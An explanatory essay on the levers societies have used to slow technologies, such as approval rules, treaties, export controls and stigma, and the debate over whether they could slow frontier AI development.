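# How societies have slowed technologies, and which of those levers would work on AI

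## What it means to slow a technology

Slowing a technology means making people develop or adopt it more slowly. Governments have done this with approval rules, treaties and export controls. Courts have done it by awarding damages, funders by withdrawing money, scientists by agreeing not to run certain experiments, and the public by treating some kinds of work as disgraceful. Each of these is a lever, a way for people inside or outside a field to slow it. Since the early 2020s, researchers and policymakers have argued over whether the same levers would work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some think such models could cause a catastrophe and want more time to prepare. Others doubt that anyone can gain that time, or think doing so would mean giving up too much.

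Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing" to cover three things. Progress in general can slow, as it would if funding for AI declined. Effort can shift away from work that leads more directly to dangerous results, as it would if worry about very large models sent people and money to other projects. Or researchers can halt a category of work until they are confident that it is safe, which for some systems might mean forever. Grace includes measures that aim only at safety, because demanding safety before the next step implies slower progress even if nobody wants slowness for its own sake.

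*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model of a speed limit. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, through development or deployment, and can never scale it back down. A regulator sets a cap for each period and can change it in response to new information. The firm faces no penalty below the cap and an infinite penalty above it. Grace's general slowdown is then a cap that rises more slowly than the firm would scale up by itself, and her halt is a cap that stays fixed until there is evidence of safety. Her shift of effort does not fit the model, because a single scale cannot show which kind of AI people are building. In the model, delay allows time to learn facts about a technology that emerge without further scaling, but it also postpones the benefits. Other facts emerge only when people scale the technology up, which risks irreversible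 harm.

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* links it to the date when developers in one country, or in all countries, create AIs above a specified level of capability. Restraint is a stronger term, which Matthijs Maas (2022) uses in *Paths Untaken* for a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology.

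Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is over who would be slowed. Absolute slowing delays the technology everywhere, while relative slowing delays one country or company compared with another. Suppose country A leads country B by twelve months. If both stop work for six months, the world's most capable model arrives six months late and A keeps its lead. If only B stops, perhaps because A has cut off its supply of chips, B falls further behind and the most capable model arrives on schedule. If only A stops, the frontier is held back only until B catches up. In the two-country game in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), B does catch up, but it takes longer than twelve months because less knowledge flows from leader to follower as the gap closes.

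The stage a lever affects matters just as much. Development means creating a more capable system, and deployment means putting a system to use, inside or outside the company that built it. A ban on sales restricts deployment and may leave development unaffected, although *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) notes that technologies few people deploy also tend to improve slowly. For single projects, *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes non-development, a decision never to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one.

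### The seven levers

A lever can be used well beyond its original purpose. Until 1996, US officials used arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography, which they had classed as a "defense article". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, cites the episode as a precedent. The table lists this case alongside the other six levers.

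| Lever | Who pulls it | What it acts on | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | Regulators, legislatures | Permission to test, build or sell | The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s | Grace |
| Liability | Injured people, courts, insurers | Money, through the expected cost of causing harm | Fear of lawsuits can lead an organization to leave an AI system unbuilt | Chappidi and Singh |
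| Withdrawal of funding | Governments, investors, donors | Money, through the budget for the work | The US defense research agency DARPA ended its Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought "machines that think", in the early 1990s | Maas |
| Norms among researchers | Scientists, journals, companies | People, and what they agree to work on or publish | Early recombinant DNA researchers organized a moratorium, then guidelines that prohibited certain experiments | Grace |
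| Moratoria and test bans between states | Governments, by agreement | Permission, in several countries at once | Treaties ended the weather-control programs of the Vietnam War era | Maas |
| Export controls | Governments of supplier countries | Inputs and know-how | US arms-export rules held back private cryptography until 1996 | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
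| Public stigma | Voters, customers, activists, colleagues | Reputation | Scientists in many countries barely pursue human cloning, with no explicit agreement between those countries | Grace |

In practice the levers overlap. Maas credits treaties with the end of military weather control. In preliminary results reported by Maastricht University (2019), Zahar Koretsky attributes the American side of that change to stigma and funding cuts. The public liked the promise of cloud seeding until it learned that the technology had been used in the Vietnam War, and the outcry pushed the government into quietly cutting the funds. By 2000 the United States spent barely a million dollars a year on it. These levers ended the federal program, but small-scale seeding against drought continued.

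### How a frontier model is made

The levers that can affect frontier AI depend on how companies produce it. The basic input is compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Compute comes from specialized chips that very few firms can make. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. An input like this is a chokepoint, because whoever controls its few suppliers can control everyone else's access to it. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which makes it fairly easy to find.

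Training takes place in those data centers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides it into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network a vast quantity of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, known as weights, whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. It needs less compute and more human labor. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives investors some influence over the field. Lawmakers can also measure the compute used in a training run and set a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies.

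Better algorithms weaken that hold. Barnett gives estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, then in two years the same capability, over the same training time, would need about 11,000 chips at the low estimate and fewer than 30 at the high one. Chip controls don't directly restrict algorithms, which researchers carry in their heads and publish in papers. Restricting those would require norms and limits on research.

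Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the AI Impacts case studies discussed below, argues in *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation, because copying an existing technology is far simpler than inventing it. Once trained, an AI model is a file of weights. The weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte and would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster with only a few of them can run it afterwards. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and no developer can yet prove to an outsider that it has deleted every one. A rival without the weights may still be able to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs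 of a stronger "teacher". Distillation spreads abilities cheaply, though it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about this stage. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and a rule that takes effect when a model is sold would come too late to affect that use.

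### Why slowing is hard to measure

Claiming that a lever delayed a technology by ten years means comparing the date it arrived with the date it would have arrived without the lever. Nobody can observe the second date, so analysts usually estimate it by extending an earlier trend. Korzekwa, for example, points out that nuclear plants grew cheaper as countries built more of them until about 1970, and he attributes much of the later reversal to regulation and public opposition. The estimated delay depends on how long the analyst thinks the early trend would have lasted.

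Trends also break for reasons unrelated to restraint. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies that had paused and then grown unusually fast, as they should if unused inputs pile up during a pause. Only one had paused because of an outside cause. In optical cables, by contrast, performance stalled because of technical details of the cables themselves, then caught up with its old trend. A flat stretch on a chart is therefore weak evidence that anyone held the technology back. And if a technology later catches up with its old trend, even a long pause causes little lasting delay.

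Maas observes that failures of arms control are famous, while weapons that no one built are rarely remembered. The edited volume *Technologies in Decline* describes a similar "innovation bias" in the social study of technology, where scholars have focused far more on the rise of technologies than on their fall.

Chappidi and Singh's work on abandoned AI systems suggests that anyone who learned about abandonment only from public controversies would greatly overrate ethics as a cause. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that organizations had abandoned, 77 of them after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 of the 91. They then surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems and 5 they thought their organizations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns figured in 3 of these 17 cases, and problems in development, such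 as poor data or weak performance, in 14. The survey was tiny and drew on professional networks, so its proportions mean little by themselves. The contrast is still informative, because a database of controversies will naturally include systems that were abandoned because of controversy.

### Two collections of cases

Similar problems affect the two best-known attempts to collect historical cases with AI in mind. One is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay. The project looks for cases where someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not directly affect them, such as ethical objections or risks to strangers. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then pick a promising one and study how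 much value people gave up and why.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* investigates three cases and estimates the value forgone in each. The estimate for geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The estimate for nuclear power in some countries is $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with thousands of lives. The estimate for vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, is trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives for COVID-19 alone. The page also lists eleven other candidates, from airships to fracking, as plausible but uninvestigated.

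Korzekwa's main doubt about the three studies is that it is unclear who could have pocketed these sums. Faster vaccines would have been worth a great deal to society, but perhaps not to Pfizer. He cannot say whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion, and if it was small for every actor who had a choice, the cases hardly fit the project's definition. Also, because the researchers look for technologies that people resisted, their collection is evidence that resistance happens but not of how often it succeeds. Estimating that would require also counting the tempting technologies that people tried to stop and that went ahead anyway.

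Maas has compiled a much broader list. In a comment on LessWrong, he put it at about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and added that many still needed much more analysis. In an accompanying table, he rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case would transfer to advanced AI, though he labels these ratings subjective. The list's breadth is useful for finding forgotten cases, but a good number of its cases involve no lever. For example, weavers went some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, seemingly because no one had thought of it before it appeared in 1733. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

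Many of the candidates may have failed for technical or economic reasons, and would have failed without any restraint. Maas lists the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century under cultural preference, since buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. But batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which seems enough to explain the decline. The two causes are also hard to separate, because short range and easy starting were part of what gave electric cars their feminine image, so the case is not evidence that culture can overcome a strong economic incentive. Nuclear-powered aircraft have the same weakness as an example, since Maas says they were abandoned because of both risk concerns and costs.

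Maas anticipates the objection. He grants that some projects ended because their backers thought them unworkable or too expensive, but warns that every abandoned technology looks unworkable in hindsight because nobody went on to make it work. He says restraint appears to reflect genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". Settling the dispute requires, for each case, records of what decision-makers believed at the time and, where possible, evidence from a place that did not hold back. This evidence is better for nuclear power than for most technologies, because France went on building reactors after Italy had given them up. Geoengineering offers no such comparison, because no country has deployed it at scale.

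## The case that AI can be slowed as other technologies were

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, most people who feared that AI might cause human extinction were trying to make it safe, and few had thought seriously about delaying it. Grace saw a double standard in people who would spend years trying to design a superhuman machine with acceptable goals but dismissed the idea of persuading others not to build one as too ambitious. She guessed that some efforts to slow AI would be worthwhile, but argued mainly that nobody had good grounds for ruling them out.

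### Economic pressure is finite

Grace argues that a machine that would probably kill its maker along with everyone else is worthless to the maker, so people would build it only by mistake. The harder case is a system that endangers the world but benefits the people who decide whether to build it, perhaps because the harm would come much later. For that case, she lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including strep A vaccines, fracking, gene drives and new recreational drugs. During the US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

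Valuable technologies can also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. The penicillin case only partly supports her, because hardly anyone in the 1930s had seen the mold's value. Investors have already noticed AI, and Korzekwa points out that Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by early 2023.

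She also suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force, however small, as unlimited. They assume that a rule is worthless unless it can stop every dangerous project, and that a delay is worthless unless it can last forever. But the incentive to build AI is finite, and a fine, a lost grant or a damaged reputation reduces it. Whether a lever works then depends on how large the reduction is compared with the incentive, which someone would have to estimate case by case.

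### Coordination without a world government

Grace points out that large numbers of people often behave alike without any agreement. This is part of her answer to the usual objection that if one developer or country slows down, a less careful one will take its place. Many people find Victorian clothes beautiful, but hardly anyone wears them in the street because it would look strange. Governments could similarly pass much the same AI laws without negotiating, since each has its own reasons to fear losing power to machines it cannot control. Grace notes that countries with quite different cultures have already become similarly cautious about many of the technologies on her list.

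She also doubts that AI development is an arms race in the sense used in game theory. In her version of an arms race, two players each choose whether to build, and building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Grace changes the game by adding a chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. If that chance is 50 percent, a player can expect these payoffs:

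| | The other player builds | The other player holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold off** | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best move is now to copy the other. If both hold off, neither has a reason to change course, so each needs to be confident that the other intends to hold off.

The result depends on how likely disaster is. If *p* is the chance of disaster, building alone has a payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is better than holding off as long as *p* is below 45 percent. If the other player is building anyway, building is the better choice until *p* reaches 90 percent. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. At those odds, her game is an ordinary arms race again unless the players consider extinction roughly 8 to 17 times as bad as winning is good. Many people would readily accept that ratio, and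 Grace says herself that her payoffs are made up. But a government that puts the risk at 1 percent, or at zero, would see little reason to hold off.

In a more elaborate model by Grace, each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one case that sounds like a clear argument for racing, AI that does not share its makers' goals has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. Going all out for safety cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. It is still the player's best choice in the model, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. This depends on the rival using the research, which a secretive or dismissive rival might not do. Grace thinks her models are flawed in many ways, and claims only that it is far from obvious that racing is the right response to a racer.

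### Why a short delay might be worth having

Even huge efforts might delay advanced AI by only a couple of years. Grace thinks that could be enough to matter, since some of the world's eight billion people could use each extra year to work on the problem. Relations between rival countries may improve in that time. Public opinion can also shift quickly when a lot of evidence arrives at once, as happened in February 2020, and a one-year delay might lead people to accept several more years.

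She also thinks regulators don't need to understand AI well to slow it. Ill-informed rules slow things down every day, usually by accident. This is plausible for a general slowdown, but it is little help to anyone who wants to hold back dangerous systems while safety research continues, because a clumsy rule could easily slow both.

Grace also found ordinary people easier to convince than AI experts expected, though she admitted that her evidence was thin. Later polling supports her. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. The poll question did not measure what they would give up to slow it.

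### Many causes, many places to intervene

Grace argues that restraint is common, and Maas argues that it is more common than the record suggests and has happened for many different reasons. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. This count is more informative than a list of abandoned programs because it includes the ones that went ahead. But the bomb already existed when nearly all of these states decided, so their decisions limited its spread and show little about whether anyone could have prevented its invention.

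Many of the other causes on Maas's list have nothing to do with fear of the technology. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons program and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early version of the internet. Conflicts of interest among the French state elite ended the country's hovertrains. AI research may have lost decades because early money and attention went to systems built on explicit symbols and rules rather than to neural networks.

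Maas sees each of these causes as a possible point of intervention. Without waiting for a treaty, lawyers who want to slow AI could try to change how policymakers see the technology, alter the interests of the institutions involved, or redirect investment in hardware. But reformers can't always reproduce a historical cause deliberately. For example, nobody can reliably start a dispute between two ministries, and a reformer who did might not get the intended result.

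He also notes that a single country could restrain a technology more easily when the technology had a long and uncertain path to completion with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution owned the work, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these conditions absent or weaker in AI. Public dislike has clearly grown since then. The other two conditions still look absent or weak, because several competing companies develop frontier AI and sell products at every stage.

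### What the case studies add

Korzekwa, drawing largely on Heninger's research, explains how such restraint can hold for decades. He thinks norms are strongest when they support enforceable rules. For example, he imagines that a company that infected volunteers with COVID-19 in defiance of regulators and medical ethics would risk not just a fine but losing its standing in medicine, and perhaps going out of business. He argues that the world would be much safer if people came to see building AI in defiance of regulations as equally villainous.

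Regulators' own incentives reinforce this. The public blames them for approving something that goes wrong, but gives them little credit for approving something that goes well and does not hold them accountable for refusing something good. Korzekwa is impressed that regulators can block technologies worth many billions of dollars, and thinks this lopsided blame is one reason they can. He sees no particular reason for AI to be different, but is unsure whether an AI regulator would have the same incentives. A government that wanted its companies to win an AI race might well blame the regulator for delay.

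Scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is small and politicians defer to what looks like its official view. At that stage, one prestigious scientist can change the field's direction. This happened in geoengineering, where papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 within about three years of a journal editor breaking the taboo on the subject. Korzekwa doubts that a similar taboo could work on AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it.

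Korzekwa's point that rarely deployed technologies improve slowly is based on how costs fall. For many technologies, each doubling of the total amount produced lowers the cost by a constant fraction. If that fraction is 20 percent, four doublings reduce the cost to 41 percent of the original, but restrictions that allow only two doublings leave it at 64 percent. The higher cost makes the technology less attractive, which keeps deployment low. Korzekwa is very uncertain how strong this effect would be for AI, since developers may be able to build dangerous systems without deploying them widely.

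Heninger's geoengineering study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), argues that such cases suggest human-level AI could be feasible and still not be built. He concludes from nuclear power that political decisions can determine whether people use a technology, and that small groups of advocates can block single projects and then build national movements.

### How much did anyone really give up?

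The case studies are persuasive only if the people who held back were tempted, so Korzekwa's doubt about who could have captured the value is central. Heninger's study of nuclear power, also published as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), makes it possible to separate private savings from public benefits. It estimates the effects of moving a fifth of US electricity from coal to nuclear plants under cheaper regulation. The move would save about $16 billion a year in direct costs. It would also avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage and about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution, but a power company cannot charge anyone for these public benefits. If the new plants replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero.

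Germany gives better evidence of real sacrifice. Closing half of its nuclear plants added an estimated $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, not counting climate damage or about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The study put the benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion. A democratic government accepted these losses, so Heninger's cases do include real sacrifice, though of billions of dollars rather than trillions.

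Korzekwa's doubt matters even more for AI, because he expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The three cases may therefore be evidence that societies can turn down large public benefits, but not that companies or governments will give up large gains of their own.

### What advocates want in 2026

The most detailed recent plan is Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, with several companies advancing slowly and sharing everything except their model weights.

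The economy would still change quickly under the proposed slowdown. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth roughly doubling every year, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the plan, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Semafor's columnist thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale about world leaders setting politics and greed aside.

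By December the group wanted to start immediately. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) replied to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers should resume only if talks failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China.

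Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Smaller measures would gain much less time. Amodei had suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve later ones. The group estimates from its modeling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months.

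Grace argued that coordination often needs no central agreement, and that slowing AI by even a year or two could be valuable. The AI Futures Project instead wants a verified deal between the two leading AI powers that lasts for many years, which is close to what she thought people wrongly assumed all coordination must look like. If Lifland is right about the time needed, Grace's examples of informal coordination are less helpful than they seem.

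### What must be true of AI

To slow AI, levers must work on developers who expect to keep much of the profit themselves, and they must reach nearly everyone capable of building a dangerous system. The older examples cannot settle whether they would. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. If so, rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be good enough.

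Authorities must also be able to see what they are restricting. A half-built reactor is easy to recognize, but Korzekwa warns that a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. If rules on release don't also slow the work inside companies, governments will need other rules that do. And if Lifland is right, the delay has to last for years and begin before companies automate AI research, which leaves much less time than campaigners against earlier technologies had.

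## The case that the old levers would fail on AI or do more harm than good

Critics of slowing AI make two separate arguments. One is that the levers would fail because the incentives to build AI are so strong. The other is that the levers might succeed in slowing AI but do harm by protecting large companies, staying in force too long or denying people the benefits. Nora Belrose makes both arguments in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She thinks a global pause on AI research would probably fail to achieve its goals, and that even if it succeeded, the worldwide authority needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. Critics who rely on past cases have more difficulty combining the two arguments, because any case in which a lever did lasting harm is also evidence that levers can slow a technology.

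### Stronger incentives than any lever has faced

Maas is fairly hopeful about restraint, but the conditions he thinks made it easier also support the first argument. When a technology had a single owner and earned nothing before completion, its survival depended on a few people. DARPA could end its search for "machines that think" by redirecting one budget, and a Soviet committee could end OGAS. A frontier AI company sells each model while it works on the next, and if it stops, its competitors carry on. Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

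AI may also be worth far more than any technology people have held back before. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could push world economic growth above 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30 percent a year, output would increase tenfold in about nine years, instead of the 78 years it takes at 3 percent.

Such a jump could happen in one of their models, where an economy consists of many necessary tasks and AI takes over nine-tenths of them at almost no cost. Workers and equipment can then move to the remaining tenth, where each task gets ten times as much of both, so total output rises at least tenfold. In general, if *f* is the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, output is multiplied by *f* raised to the power (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*. *ρ* is a negative number that is closer to zero the more plenty in one task can make up for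 scarcity in another. With *f* at 0.1 and *ρ* at −1, output rises a hundredfold.

The model assumes practically unlimited AI labor. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, and conceded that the gains might arrive too gradually to count as explosive growth. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%.

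They then considered whether regulation could prevent it. Governments might limit training runs above about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, bar unsupervised AI from places such as courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright law to cut off training data. History offers little guidance, because few if any technologies have been able to raise output tenfold. The closest parallel they found is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s smugglers often got machines, blueprints and workers out. England repealed the bans in the 1840s, by which time they seemed futile.

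The English case is good evidence that a valuable technology is hard to contain once it exists. It is weak evidence about whether a country can hold back its own industry, because England never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines. There have been almost no such attempts, so the record contains few failures as well as few successes.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which has imperfectly slowed the spread of weapons, than like nuclear energy regulation. They reason that AI could bring both enormous wealth and an overwhelming military advantage. They grant that the huge computing facilities behind today's models make regulation easier than it looked a decade earlier. But training gets cheaper as algorithms and chips improve, and the human brain shows that human-level ability needs no more energy or data than one person uses.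 If AI ever came close to that efficiency, enforcing a limit would be like tracking every child born in the world.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think controls would lose their effect much sooner. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Their uranium comparison is more convincing for running a model than for training one, since anyone training a frontier model still needs chips from a handful of factories. The gap of a few months measures how quickly followers catch up with developers who keep advancing, not how quickly they would advance if those developers stopped, especially if they had been learning from the leaders' models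 through distillation.

The table collects the features that these critics and others use to distinguish AI from technologies that people have restrained.

| Feature | Technologies that people restrained | Frontier AI | Who stresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income during development | Often none before completion | Companies sell products at every stage | Maas |
| Ownership | Often a single institution | Several competing companies | Maas |
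| Public feeling | Often hostile | Less hostile in 2022, though dislike has grown since | Maas |
| Economic value | Far less than a tenfold rise in output | Possibly a tenfold rise or more | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Military value | Slight for nuclear energy | Possibly an overwhelming advantage | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Cost of building | Rose for nuclear plants after about 1970 | Falls for any given level of ability | Erdil and Besiroglu |
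| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium for nuclear weapons | Nothing as hard to get around | Kapoor and Narayanan |
| Copying | Each reactor takes years to build | A trained model is a file | Barnett |

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, because the rules would have to hold for several decades, possibly across the whole world. But they accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects. Their review therefore counts heavily against a permanent ban, but hardly at all against the delay of a year or two Grace had in mind. Even the ten-year delay in Plan A is shorter than the period they considered.

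Erdil and Besiroglu later co-founded Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is "the full automation of the economy". Its essay *The future of AI is already written* goes further and denies that people have a real choice. According to *Human Agency at Stake*, the essay argues that people discover technologies rather than forge them, and that nobody controls the path technology takes. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that societies can still choose which technologies to advance first. They may also be able to choose when, since penicillin could have arrived years earlier than it did.

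Those who want governments to be able to slow AI have two better arguments than pointing to old cases. Barnett argues that governments can preserve their ability to restrain AI while giving up fairly little, if they act soon. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

### Safety rules as a barrier to competitors

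The second argument is that regulation can favor large companies, because testing, legal advice and paperwork cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. A compliance bill of $10 million a year is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that takes in $100 million. In a speech covered by the Dallas Express, the US antitrust official Gail Slater warned that premature regulation can shut out startups and entrench companies that can afford to comply.

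This suspicion grew in September 2026, when Amodei called for an intentional slowdown and asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate it. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, responded that companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption together want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said he was speaking for himself, and did not name Anthropic. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

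Opponents of monopoly share the suspicion, but not all of them dislike regulation. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse" but also proposes a way to structure safety talks between the companies. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert said companies have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another opposed an exemption, arguing that the leading developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. That expert wanted the government to impose rules in advance instead.

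These critics make a good case against letting the largest companies write the rules, but they do not show that such rules would fail to slow AI. A market with three developers might be easier to slow than one with thirty, because a regulator would have fewer companies to watch, though customers and would-be competitors would be worse off. The usual reply is that lawmakers can spare small companies by setting a compute threshold high enough to cover only the largest training runs. Such a threshold works less well as training gets cheaper, because smaller companies can then build the systems the rule was meant to cover.

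### Rules that last too long or cover the wrong things

Even a rule made for a good reason may stay in force after that reason has gone. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that Congress would pass laws that new technology would make obsolete, and preferred agency guidance because it is easier to withdraw. A temporary measure can also become permanent, as Germany's three-month halt at its oldest nuclear plants did in 2011.

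Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a warning. The US government controlled exports of it, proposed that the government always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back these restrictions. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, which suggests how much can be lost by restricting a technology before anyone knows what it is for.

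Still, the government did lift those controls, just as England lifted its ban on exporting machinery. Both cases show that governments can end a bad rule, though it may last for years or decades first.

Rules can also rely on categories that are too coarse. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a law that labels all AI used in hiring or insurance "high-risk". The label would cover both a system that rejects applicants and one that only turns scanned forms into text. A rule that classes every decision as either automated or not has a similar problem, because it discourages new forms of human oversight that fall between the two.

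A pause that covers only part of the work may be worse than none. *We're Not Ready* warns that researchers could move to countries without a pause, or that a ban on large training runs could leave people free to improve algorithms, post-training and hardware. When the ban ended, or someone found a method it did not cover, progress might be extraordinarily fast. AI Impacts found too few comparable pauses to estimate from history how likely this is.

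Successful restraint can also do great harm. In Grace's example of strep A vaccines, the disease kept killing people throughout the ban on human trials. A vaccine might not have saved most of them, but critics can reasonably ask what harm an AI ban would do. Maas notes that even people who worry most about humanity's long-term future generally want someone to build safe advanced AI eventually, partly because it could help prevent other catastrophes.

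### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, that its economic effects depend on how quickly organizations adopt it, and that people can keep control of how they use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They worry more about people using AI for war, crime or exploitation, and about a few companies or governments gaining too much power.

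They therefore reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licenses to build models and bans on open models. They think these policies would be impractical to enforce, and harmful if they worked. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the few permitted companies would have the access that safety research needs. Defenders would lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while determined attackers trained their own models.

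Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defenses in email filters, browsers and staff training. They would defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, measures that help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

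They also object that a democratic state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They argue that estimates of catastrophic risk are personal judgments that differ by orders of magnitude. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that controls would have to keep growing as capabilities spread, from chips to open models and then perhaps to researchers' movement between countries. They ask supporters of controls where they would stop.

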